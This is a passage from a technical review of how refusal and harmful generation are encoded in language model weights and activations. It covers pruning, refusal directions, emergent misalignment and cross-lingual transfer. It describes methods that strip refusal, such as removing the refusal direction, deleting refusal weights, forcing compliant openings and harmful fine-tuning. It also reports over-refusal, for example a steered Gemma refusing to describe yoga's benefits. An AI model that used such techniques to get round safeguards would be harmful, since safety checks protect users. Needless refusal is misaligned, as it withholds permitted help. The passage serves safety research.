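An intact model refuses most harmful requests, which hides whether it could have answered them. The researchers therefore also tested each model with its refusals bypassed, either by beginning the answer with a few compliant words, by deleting weights that refusal depends on, or by doing both.

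B-TAP deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The largest edit to the 7B model in the previous section's table removed about 160 million. On AdvBench requests with a compliant opening, the mean harm score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama and from 0.17 to 0.00 in the 14B Qwen model.

The effect was smaller on the HEx-PHI requests when the researchers used both ways of bypassing refusal. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so the model kept about half its measured ability to give harmful answers. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B).

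The pruned models usually went back to refusing when they were given only a compliant opening. When refusal was also disabled, they often wrote repetitive or meaningless text. This seems to happen mostly on harmful topics, because a judge model rated the coherence of their trivia answers at 0.94 out of 1 for Llama and 0.93 for the 14B Qwen model, almost the same as before pruning.

### Controls

Deleting so few weights usually doesn't matter. As a control, the researchers deleted random weights of similar size, taking the same number from each matrix as B-TAP had. Neither harmfulness nor utility changed noticeably.

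In a stricter control, the researchers kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next group in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, but less than deleting the top group did, and the gap was widest when the researchers used both ways of bypassing refusal. In Llama the gap was modest, though deleting the next group damaged instruction following more. The ranking is informative, but it has no sharp boundary between weights that produce harmful answers and weights that do not.

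The researchers also applied B-TAP to factual knowledge, using TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. Deleting the weights that produce correct answers reduced harmful generation roughly in proportion to the loss of accuracy. B-TAP evidently cannot isolate every ability, which makes its success in isolating harmful generation more meaningful.

### One set of weights for many kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a model uses separate weights to produce different kinds of harmful content, such as malware and hate speech. They chose weights using one category of harm, pruned them, and tested the model on another category. They removed any request that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights chosen on malware also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The same happened with almost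 every other pair of categories.

The weights selected for different harm categories also overlapped substantially, while their overlap with weights selected on TriviaQA was close to zero. This contrast may come partly from the length and form of the answers, since trivia answers are a few words long and harmful answers often run to several paragraphs. Subtracting the weights needed for Alpaca, which contains longer answers, should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

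### Side effects near the target

Deleting the weights that produce harmful answers somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.69 to 0.65 in the 14B Qwen model. Instruction following declined most, partly because the pruned models refused too often.

Standard tests understate this problem because they contain few questions close to harmful topics. The researchers therefore wrote harmless questions about financial advice, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterward. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but after pruning the 14B model apologized in 73.0% of its answers and the 32B model in 45.9%, whereas neither had apologized before.

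B-TAP had a similar side effect when used on a different behavior. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used it to reduce factual sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt a user's false belief, by deleting 1,000 weights from each of two models. The models then adopted users' false beliefs less often and did about as well as before on general tests, but they also accepted correct information from reliable sources less often. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Even repeating the original search with new samples of data gave an overlap of only 70% to 85%, so a third is substantial. Deleting a small set of weights can thus leave scores on the usual utility tests almost unchanged, even when those weights affect more than the behavior used to find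 them.

### Refusing, producing and recognizing harm

Neurologists use double dissociation to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. If an injury impairs speech but not comprehension, comprehension may simply be easier, but that can't explain another injury that impairs comprehension and spares speech. Orgad and colleagues used the same logic, deleting weights for one ability and measuring the others. The abilities were producing a harmful answer, refusing a harmful request, detecting that a request is harmful, and explaining why it is harmful.

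| Model and weights deleted | Harm score | Refusal rate | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful | Quality of explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 4.6 |
| Llama, harmful answers | 0.04 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 4.2 |
| Llama, refusal | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B, none | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
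| Qwen 14B, harmful answers | 0.00 | 0.99 or more | 0.90 | 0.08 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 14B, refusal | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 3.7 |

The harm scores for intact models and for models without the harmful-answer weights come from tests with a compliant opening. The models without refusal weights did not need one.

Both models refused almost every harmful request when the weights for harmful answers were removed, but they wrote harmful answers freely when the weights for refusal were removed instead. Each behavior can therefore occur without the weights for the other.

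The pruned models mostly kept their ability to detect and explain harm after losing the ability to generate harmful answers. However, Llama labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2% before pruning. Both models could still explain harms, but a user would rarely have seen this because they refused nearly every request to do so. The scores in the table come from tests in which the researchers supplied the first words of the answer.

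Deleting refusal weights damaged the models' judgement of harm more clearly than deleting the weights that produce harmful answers. After the refusal weights were deleted, the 14B Qwen model recognized only 63% of harmful requests as harmful. After a larger edit that followed Wei and colleagues' method, it recognized 18%, and some of its explanations were absurd. For example, it objected to a request for help with a cyberattack because the attack would be expensive and slow. Understanding harm therefore seems to share more weights with refusing than with producing harmful answers.

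The sets of weights for the four abilities hardly overlapped, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. But the researchers also selected refusal weights in two ways, both of which suppressed refusal, and in Llama those two sets overlapped by only 0.02%. Since two sets for the same behavior can be almost completely different, low overlap between sets for different behaviors is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, and the changes in behavior are better evidence.

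### How the weights spread across layers

Refusal also seems to be more concentrated within the model. Orgad and colleagues started with the weights whose removal suppresses refusal, then looked for the shortest run of consecutive layers where deleting those weights worked as well as deleting the full set. Five to seven layers were enough, between 11% and 16% of each model. They describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that remain intact.

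The same search did not find a short run of layers for harmful answers. Restricting the deletion to the first or second half of the layers did not reproduce the effect of deleting the full set in any model. In Llama, which has 32 layers, one 16-layer run reproduced the effect, but no eight-layer run tested within it came close. In the Qwen models, no run covering half the layers reproduced it.

The comparison is uneven because the refusal weights came from Wei and colleagues' method, which deletes thousands of times more weights than B-TAP. Even five layers of the refusal set probably contain far more weights than the whole set for harmful answers. The search shows that changing only a few layers is enough to suppress refusal, but deleting more weights per layer might also have suppressed harmful answers in fewer layers.

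### When the separation appears in training

Most base models can write harmful text, so the ability does not come from safety training, but safety training might separate it from the model's other abilities. To measure this separation, Orgad and colleagues deleted increasing numbers of weights and recorded how much harmfulness fell for a given loss of TriviaQA accuracy. If the abilities are separable, harmfulness falls sharply while accuracy barely changes.

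Olmo 3's developers published versions of the model from successive stages of training, so comparing them can show when separability increases. The table gives the largest reduction in harm score for which accuracy fell by at most 0.10.

| Olmo 3 7B after | Compliant opening | Compliant opening, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | – |
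| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

With a compliant opening, separability rose throughout training, and the change was sharper with refusal disabled. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, raising the refusal rate from 46% to 96%, and much of the benefit disappeared when refusal was disabled. From preference training onward, pruning also damaged the model's ability to write the harmful answer.

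Other models mostly fit this pattern. With the same loss of accuracy and a compliant opening, pruning reduced harmfulness by 57.2% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 94.9% in the chat version. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, harmfulness fell by only 39.7% once the researchers disabled refusal. The base version of the 14B Qwen model appears to be an exception, with a reduction of 97.2%. It already refused or added warnings in 48% of cases, so its pretraining data may have contained examples of refusal.

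Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a smaller, more separable set of weights, which they call mechanistic compression. They caution that this effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of additional training in general. Each Olmo 3 stage changed both the data and the method, and the model had trained for longer by the time it reached preference training. A controlled experiment would have to vary the safety data or the training method while holding the rest fixed. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, the researchers also found no separation at 1.5 billion weights and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion.

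### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task causes misbehavior on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, including claims that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

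This differs from a loss of refusal, since the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies across questions.

Orgad and colleagues asked whether emergent misalignment also depends on a few weights. They used three datasets: bad medical advice, dangerous suggestions about extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 further prompts. They used those answers to choose which weights to delete from the original model, then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent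 and outside the subject of the training data.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment for all three models and all three datasets, and pruning weights chosen on one dataset often reduced it for another. The pruned models still learned the narrow behavior. After training on bad medical advice, for example, they gave bad medical advice about as readily as unpruned models did, but the behavior spread less to other subjects. Deleting random weights had no such effect. Deleting the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, which supports Betley and colleagues' view that compliance with harmful requests and emergent misalignment are different problems.

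Pruning to counter emergent misalignment sometimes did more damage to the model's other abilities. In the 14B Qwen model, deleting the weights selected using the extreme sports data significantly reduced performance on coding tests.

### Necessary, but not sufficient

The selected weights cannot produce harmful answers on their own. When Orgad and colleagues set all the other weights to zero, the model stopped working. Writing a harmful answer also requires grammar, factual knowledge and the other abilities that B-TAP is designed to protect.

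The selected weights are not strictly necessary for harmful answers, since the pruned Llama kept about half of its harm score in the hardest test on HEx-PHI. Its harm score also recovered when the prompt contained many invented conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. With 16 of these conversations, the pruned model scored 0.245 and the intact model 0.218. Other weights can evidently support harmful answers when the context encourages them strongly enough.

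Pruning gave some protection against the harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on harmless data. After training on Dolly, the intact Llama model had a harm score of 0.300 and the pruned model 0.036. The benefit was smaller in the 32B Qwen model, which scored 0.224 intact and 0.153 pruned.

Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples largely restored harmful generation in all three pruned models, though some answers had the structure of a harmful reply but lacked usable detail. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 10 for usefulness to a malicious user. The median for the unpruned models was 9, and pruning lowered the ratings. Because so few examples restored the behavior, pruning had probably disrupted the models' use of harmful knowledge without erasing much of that knowledge.

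## Finding refusal in activations

To find refusal in activations, researchers compare a model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. Arditi and colleagues found that much of the difference lies along a single direction in the residual stream, and that moving activations along it can make the model refuse or stop it from refusing. Later researchers have found other directions with the same effect and have begun to separate what the original direction combines.

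### Difference-in-means

To find such a direction, researchers run the model on harmful prompts and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position. They average these vectors, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = average over harmful prompts − average over harmless prompts

Differences between individual prompts, such as in topic, tend to cancel in the averages, leaving whatever consistently separates the two sets. Here is an invented example with two coordinates and two prompts of each kind.

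| Prompt | Activation | Extent along r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (7, 1) | 5.0 |
| Harmful 2 | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
| Harmless 1 | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Harmless 2 | (4, −4) | −0.8 |

The averages are (6, 2) and (3, −2), so r is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. Projecting each activation onto this direction gives the last column.

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful prompts from public lists and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They computed r at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's request, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would yield 160 candidates. For each model, they used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose the one candidate that controlled refusal best while changing other behavior least.

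The choice of prompts matters because r captures every consistent difference between the two sets. If the harmful requests are also longer or more technical, r will partly reflect length or technicality. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reduced this problem by building pairs from shared templates. One pair consists of a request for a tutorial on picking a front door lock and a request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan. In Qwen3-4B, directions computed from 64 such pairs changed the model's behavior more than directions computed from separately collected prompts. The comparison favors the matched pairs somewhat, since the test prompts came from the same templates.

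### Adding and removing the direction

To test whether r was enough to cause refusal, Arditi and colleagues added it to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, at the layer where they had found it. In the example above, this moves the first harmless prompt from (2, 0) to (5, 4). Its extent along r rises from 1.2 to 6.2, slightly above the harmful prompts' 5.0 and 5.4. With r added, the models began refusing requests they would normally answer. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

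To test whether refusal depended on the direction, they projected it out of the activations while the models processed 100 harmful requests. In the example, this moves the first harmful prompt from (7, 1) to (4, −3), which has no component along r. The models had refused nearly all the requests before this change, but afterward they refused far fewer and gave more unsafe answers.

The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Some had learned to refuse through preference training and others through supervised fine-tuning alone, so the result does not depend on one training method. Arditi and colleagues conclude that a single direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their evidence comes from direct requests in English.

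The removal test also relies on zero being a neutral value. In the example it is, because the harmless prompts average 0.2 along r. If they averaged 3, removing the direction would push harmful prompts past the harmless ones, to values the model might rarely produce on its own. Some researchers therefore describe refusal as affine, meaning they measure it from a reference point other than zero.

### Cones of refusal directions

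In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They adjusted a random direction until adding it caused refusals, removing it prevented them, and removing it on harmless prompts left the answers nearly unchanged.

The optimized directions had fewer side effects than the difference-in-means directions. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, optimization reduced this loss by an average of 40%. The difference-in-means direction evidently carries some information that the models use for things other than refusal.

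Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that work. They describe such a region as a cone, built from perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and at least one above zero

If b₁ points east and b₂ points north, the cone contains those two directions and everything between them, which is a quarter of the plane. A subspace containing both would cover the whole plane, including west and south. The cone excludes west and south because moving against b₁ or b₂ should weaken refusal.

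The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring the effect of removing each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. But more of the sampled directions performed poorly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Larger models may have more room for such directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 coordinates in the 14B Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one.

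A five-dimensional cone is compatible with the claim that one direction controls refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared the control gained by intervening on one, two, three or five directions at once. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one direction was enough to induce or suppress safety refusals, and adding more helped little. Several extraction methods produced different directions that worked about equally well. The cone therefore seems to be a collection of alternative directions, most of which are nearly sufficient alone.

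### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If two directions are perpendicular, removing one from an activation leaves the activation's extent along the other unchanged at that layer. The removal can still change the extent along the other direction in later layers, so perpendicularity doesn't show that the two directions control separate mechanisms.

Suppose v and r are perpendicular directions, and an activation has a component of 3 along v and 0 along r. A neuron in the next layer reads the component along v and writes the same amount along r, so the activation then has a component of 3 along r. Removing v before that layer also removes r, because the neuron then writes nothing and the component along r stays at 0.

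Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. On 128 harmful prompts, removing either direction reduced how strongly the later layers expressed the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one from the activations leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this criterion and still affected refusal more than random directions did, though each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such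 gain.

This suggests that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal. But Wollschläger and colleagues may have limited what they could find, because they optimized all the directions toward the same example answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

In the prompts that Arditi and colleagues used, harm and refusal nearly always occur together, so comparing harmful and harmless prompts can't separate them. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues added harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

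Activations clustered differently at two token positions. At the last token of the user's request, they clustered by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, they clustered by whether the model refused, so the same requests lay closer to harmless ones that the model answered. The token position therefore affects what a difference-in-means direction represents.

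Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. Their cosine similarity in Llama 2 was about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations on harmless prompts caused refusals, so that test alone could not show whether the two do different things.

The researchers therefore designed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce opposite answers. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether the request could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and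 so did adding the refusal direction.

The two directions have different effects, but it is less clear what the refusal direction represents. It pushed the answer toward "No" in the bomb case, so the unchanged "No" in the cake case does not prove that the model's judgement stayed the same. Also, a model that answers "No" to a question has not refused to answer it. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the direction may act at a shallow level by making words associated with refusal more likely. They also found that harmfulness directions varied across risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent.

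The distinction fits Weng and colleagues' finding that base models already carry information about harmfulness and that safety training mainly strengthens the response to it. The distinction also means a model can lose the response but keep the information. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed how they internally represented the instructions' harmfulness.

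### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline to answer when they don't know something, often in similar words. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether these refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in a similar format. One prompt in each set asks for something the model can't know, such as the phone number of a fictional person. Another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as a real person's private number. The other two are closely matched versions of these prompts that the model can properly answer.

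The researchers used three chat models and a version of each that was further trained on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, then computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of refusal.

At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to zero, so these two share a great deal, but they also differ. At a similarity of 0.75, they are about 41 degrees apart, and a unit vector along either one has a component of 0.94 along the direction halfway between them and 0.35 perpendicular to it.

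A probe trained to distinguish safety refusals from their matched prompts classified the knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts reached only 58% to 63% on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component. The knowledge probe may instead have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which would not help it recognize a sensitive request.

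The component specific to knowledge refusals became prominent only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues translated directions in the final layer into the words they promote. The shared direction promoted general refusal words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They propose that a model selects refusal first and the reason for it later. Adding the directions usually increased refusals, strongly in Llama but only slightly in Gemma.

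Itai and colleagues found a similar overlap in Qwen3-4B. They computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests, and intervening with one direction also changed how often the model declined the other kinds of prompt.

Refusal on command seems to differ from safety refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues instructed models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Removing the safety refusal direction did little to stop these refusals. The researchers then extracted up to five directions from pairs of refusing and helpful answers to ordinary questions. Removing these directions had little effect in Llama and made many answers incoherent in Qwen.

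The comparison between the two kinds of refusal is not quite even. The safety directions came from activations recorded before the answer, while the directions for the other kind came from activations recorded at the end of a complete answer. The model has already refused by then, so these later activations may contain little about the decision to refuse.

### Refusal in other languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Removing a direction computed from English prompts sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages too. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, usually raising compliance to around 90% or more. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which would explain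 why they are interchangeable.

The claim applies to languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests. Yoruba was the clear exception, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have less text and fewer language tools than most of the original languages. Before Ivanova removed any direction, the model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The table shows how often it complied in English and Belarusian after Ivanova removed a direction computed from each language.

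| Source of the removed direction | Compliance in English | Compliance in Belarusian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% |
| English | close to 100% | 99% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 90% or more |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% |

The English and Belarusian directions each transferred well to the other language, while the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English. This is expected with difference-in-means. If a model seldom refuses harmful requests in Bashkir, its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts will differ little in whatever produces refusal, so subtracting one average from the other can't recover it.

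Effects on Bashkir and Tajik prompts are harder to measure because compliance was already so high. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the largest increase still possible:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

By this measure, the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no clear benefit even in their own languages. The Bashkir direction scored −1.30 on Bashkir, but the score's denominator is 0.12, so this is a fall of only about 16 percentage points.

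Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusal do not transfer reliably to any other language. The Tajik direction is a partial exception, since it raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, a Δ of about 0.63.

Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in these languages even though it rarely does. Compliance here includes every answer that is not a refusal, and some of those answers may have been confused rather than harmful. The two studies suggest that a model's refusal direction is largely the same across the languages in which it has learned to refuse, and that its strength varies in other languages.

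### Which components write the direction

A direction in the residual stream is the sum of what many attention and MLP components write there. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) asked how many of these components they had to edit to get the same effect as removing the direction directly from the stream.

For each of four models, they chose the layer where removing the refusal direction worked best and considered every component before it. They then removed the direction from the outputs of individual components, leaving the rest of the residual stream alone, and gradually dropped the components that contributed least to the effect.

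| Model | Share of components kept | Share of full effect retained | ASR when editing only the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 38% | 97% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28% | 91% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 101% | 17.8% |

Editing 10 to 13 components per model was enough to retain most of the effect, so many components can write to a single direction. Editing all the remaining components had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi but a noticeable one in Qwen and Mistral, which suggests that the latter two models have some redundancy. A different search might find a smaller set of components that is also sufficient.

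Attention components made the largest individual contributions to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two MLPs in Qwen had outputs that pointed against the refusal direction. Weng and colleagues found a larger role for MLPs, but the two results need not conflict, because Weng and colleagues measured what makes refusal words more likely, while Siu and colleagues measured what builds the direction.

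Editing fewer components can also preserve other abilities. In Phi-4-mini, removing the direction from every earlier component lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 28 points on GSM8K. Editing only part of the selected components' output lowered accuracy by less than two points on each test. The other three models lost little accuracy with either method. In at least one model, then, the same direction contributes to refusal in some components and to general ability in others.

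Siu and colleagues also found that keeping 51% to 54% of the residual stream's coordinates retained most of the effect. Those coordinates hold 95% of the direction's squared length, but a random direction would look much the same. If its coordinates follow a bell curve, the largest 55% of them hold 95% of its squared length. The result therefore gives little support to their interpretation that refusal lines up with particular coordinates, which would be surprising because the residual stream has no natural axes in principle.

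As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to randomly rotated versions of the direction, which had little effect on refusal. But rotating the refusal direction changes where it points, which could explain the small effect even if the coordinates have no special role. The evidence that a limited set of components writes the direction is stronger than the evidence that it occupies a limited set of coordinates.

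### Controlling refusal and explaining it

Adding or removing a direction shows whether later layers respond to it, which the probes that chose attention heads poorly in Llama 2 could not show. Even if they do respond, the model may not normally use the direction to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

In a hypothetical model, a neuron triggers refusal when the sum of two coordinates, a and b, exceeds 1.5. a is 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, while b is always 1. The sum is therefore 2 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. Setting b to zero stops refusals, and adding 1 to b makes the model refuse harmless prompts. By these tests, b is necessary and sufficient for refusal, but it has the same value on every prompt, so it carries no information about harm.

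Difference-in-means would not select b, because its average is the same in both sets, but a search that looks only for directions with the right effects could select b. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this concern by showing that some input text changes how strongly a model expresses one of their independent directions, so that direction is not simply constant. However, they optimized the text to produce this change, so it remains unclear how much the direction varies across ordinary prompts.

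Interventions can also push a model's activations outside their usual range. Itai and colleagues found that their directions worked best in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, while changes of the same size in early layers often made the text collapse into repetition. A direction that fails at one layer may therefore still matter at another, and a strong effect may come partly from activations that no real prompt would produce.

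*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that decline to answer a question about an image when the image lacks the necessary evidence. Adding one fixed direction per model increased refusals in all 21 comparisons, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, and the direction outperformed random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels. The paper treats this as evidence that the direction can control refusal, but leaves open whether the unmodified model uses it to represent uncertainty about an image.

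## How weight-space and activation-space descriptions are related mathematically

A weight matrix affects a model only by turning one activation into another, so many claims about weights can be restated as claims about activations. For a single layer, this restatement is exact. The algebra shows that the methods that search the weights already use activations, and it predicts when ActSVD should find the same direction as difference-in-means.

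### Activations inside the weight scores

Take one layer, y = Wx, with input activation x and output activation y. Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ by a small amount ε raises the i-th output by εxⱼ and leaves the other outputs alone. If δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th output, the loss changes by εδᵢxⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore

∂L/∂W = δxᵀ,

an outer product whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢxⱼ. Every row is a multiple of x, so the matrix has rank 1. For a text of several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one outer product per token. As Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, point out, its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens.

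For one token, the SNIP score is then

|Wᵢⱼ × δᵢ × xⱼ|,

a weight times an output gradient times an input activation. The Wanda score for one token is |Wᵢⱼ × xⱼ|. The two differ only by the factor |δᵢ|, which is the same for every weight in row i. Because Wei and colleagues rank each weight only against others in its row, both scores would give the same ranking on a single token, unless δᵢ were zero. Over many tokens the rankings diverge, because SNIP counts a token more heavily when the i-th output has a larger effect on the loss there.

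If the weights' scores keep their signs, the scores in a row also add up to the score of that row's output activation. Suppose a row has weights 2 and −0.5, inputs 1 and 6, and an output gradient of 0.1. The output is 2 − 3 = −1. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives scores of 0.2 and −0.3, which sum to −0.1. The output times its own gradient is also −0.1.

*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) extends this to whole networks by proving that the scores of the weights entering a neuron have the same total as the scores of the weights leaving it. The proof requires a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The gated MLPs in most current language models do not satisfy this condition, but the sum over a row holds for any linear layer. B-TAP's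 signed scores keep this link to activations. Wei and colleagues use absolute values, which break the link and would sum to 0.5 in the example.

### ActSVD's ranks are output directions

The columns of ActSVD's matrix U are directions in a layer's output activations. Wei and colleagues use "rank" of W to mean one such direction, u, combined with the row vector uᵀW, which determines how strongly each input produces output along u. Finding U amounts to principal component analysis of the outputs without subtracting their mean, so the top direction tends to align with that mean.

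Projecting a layer's output equals projecting its matrix, because (I − rrᵀ)(Wx) = ((I − rrᵀ)W)x, an identity that Arditi and colleagues also note.

The following constructed example compares ActSVD with difference-in-means. A layer outputs (10, 1) on the safety data and (10, −1) on the utility data. The first coordinate is large on both datasets, and only the second distinguishes them.

Without the separation step, the two methods give very different directions. ActSVD's top safety direction is (10, 1) scaled to length 1, or about (0.995, 0.100). Difference-in-means gives (10, 1) − (10, −1) = (0, 2), which points along (0, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0.10. Removing ActSVD's direction would remove most of the layer's output on both datasets. This may be why removing the top safety direction from each matrix in Llama 2 destroyed its general ability.

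Removing the part of the safety output that lies along the utility direction changes the result. That part is (9.80, −0.98), and subtracting it from (10, 1) leaves (0.20, 1.98), which is proportional to (1, 10) and has a cosine of 0.995 with the difference-in-means direction.

Even when the directions agree this closely, the two edits have different effects:

| | Safety output | Utility output |
|---|---|---|
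| Before any edit | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| After subtracting ActSVD's separated part | (9.80, −0.98) | (9.81, −2.94) |
| After projecting out difference-in-means | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |

The ActSVD edit moves the safety output almost exactly to the utility output's original position, but it also moves the utility output by nearly the same amount. Projection instead sets the second coordinate of both outputs to zero.

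### When separation does not bring the methods together

The two methods agree only for some outputs. If the safety output were (10, 0) and the utility output (5, 0), difference-in-means would give the direction (1, 0), but separation would remove the whole safety output, because it lies along the utility direction. So ActSVD with separation cannot detect a refusal signal that is only a stronger version of an ordinary output.

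Separation can also remove the signal if the utility outputs vary widely along the second coordinate. If the utility projection keeps that direction as well as the first, the two directions cover the whole plane, so separation again leaves nothing.

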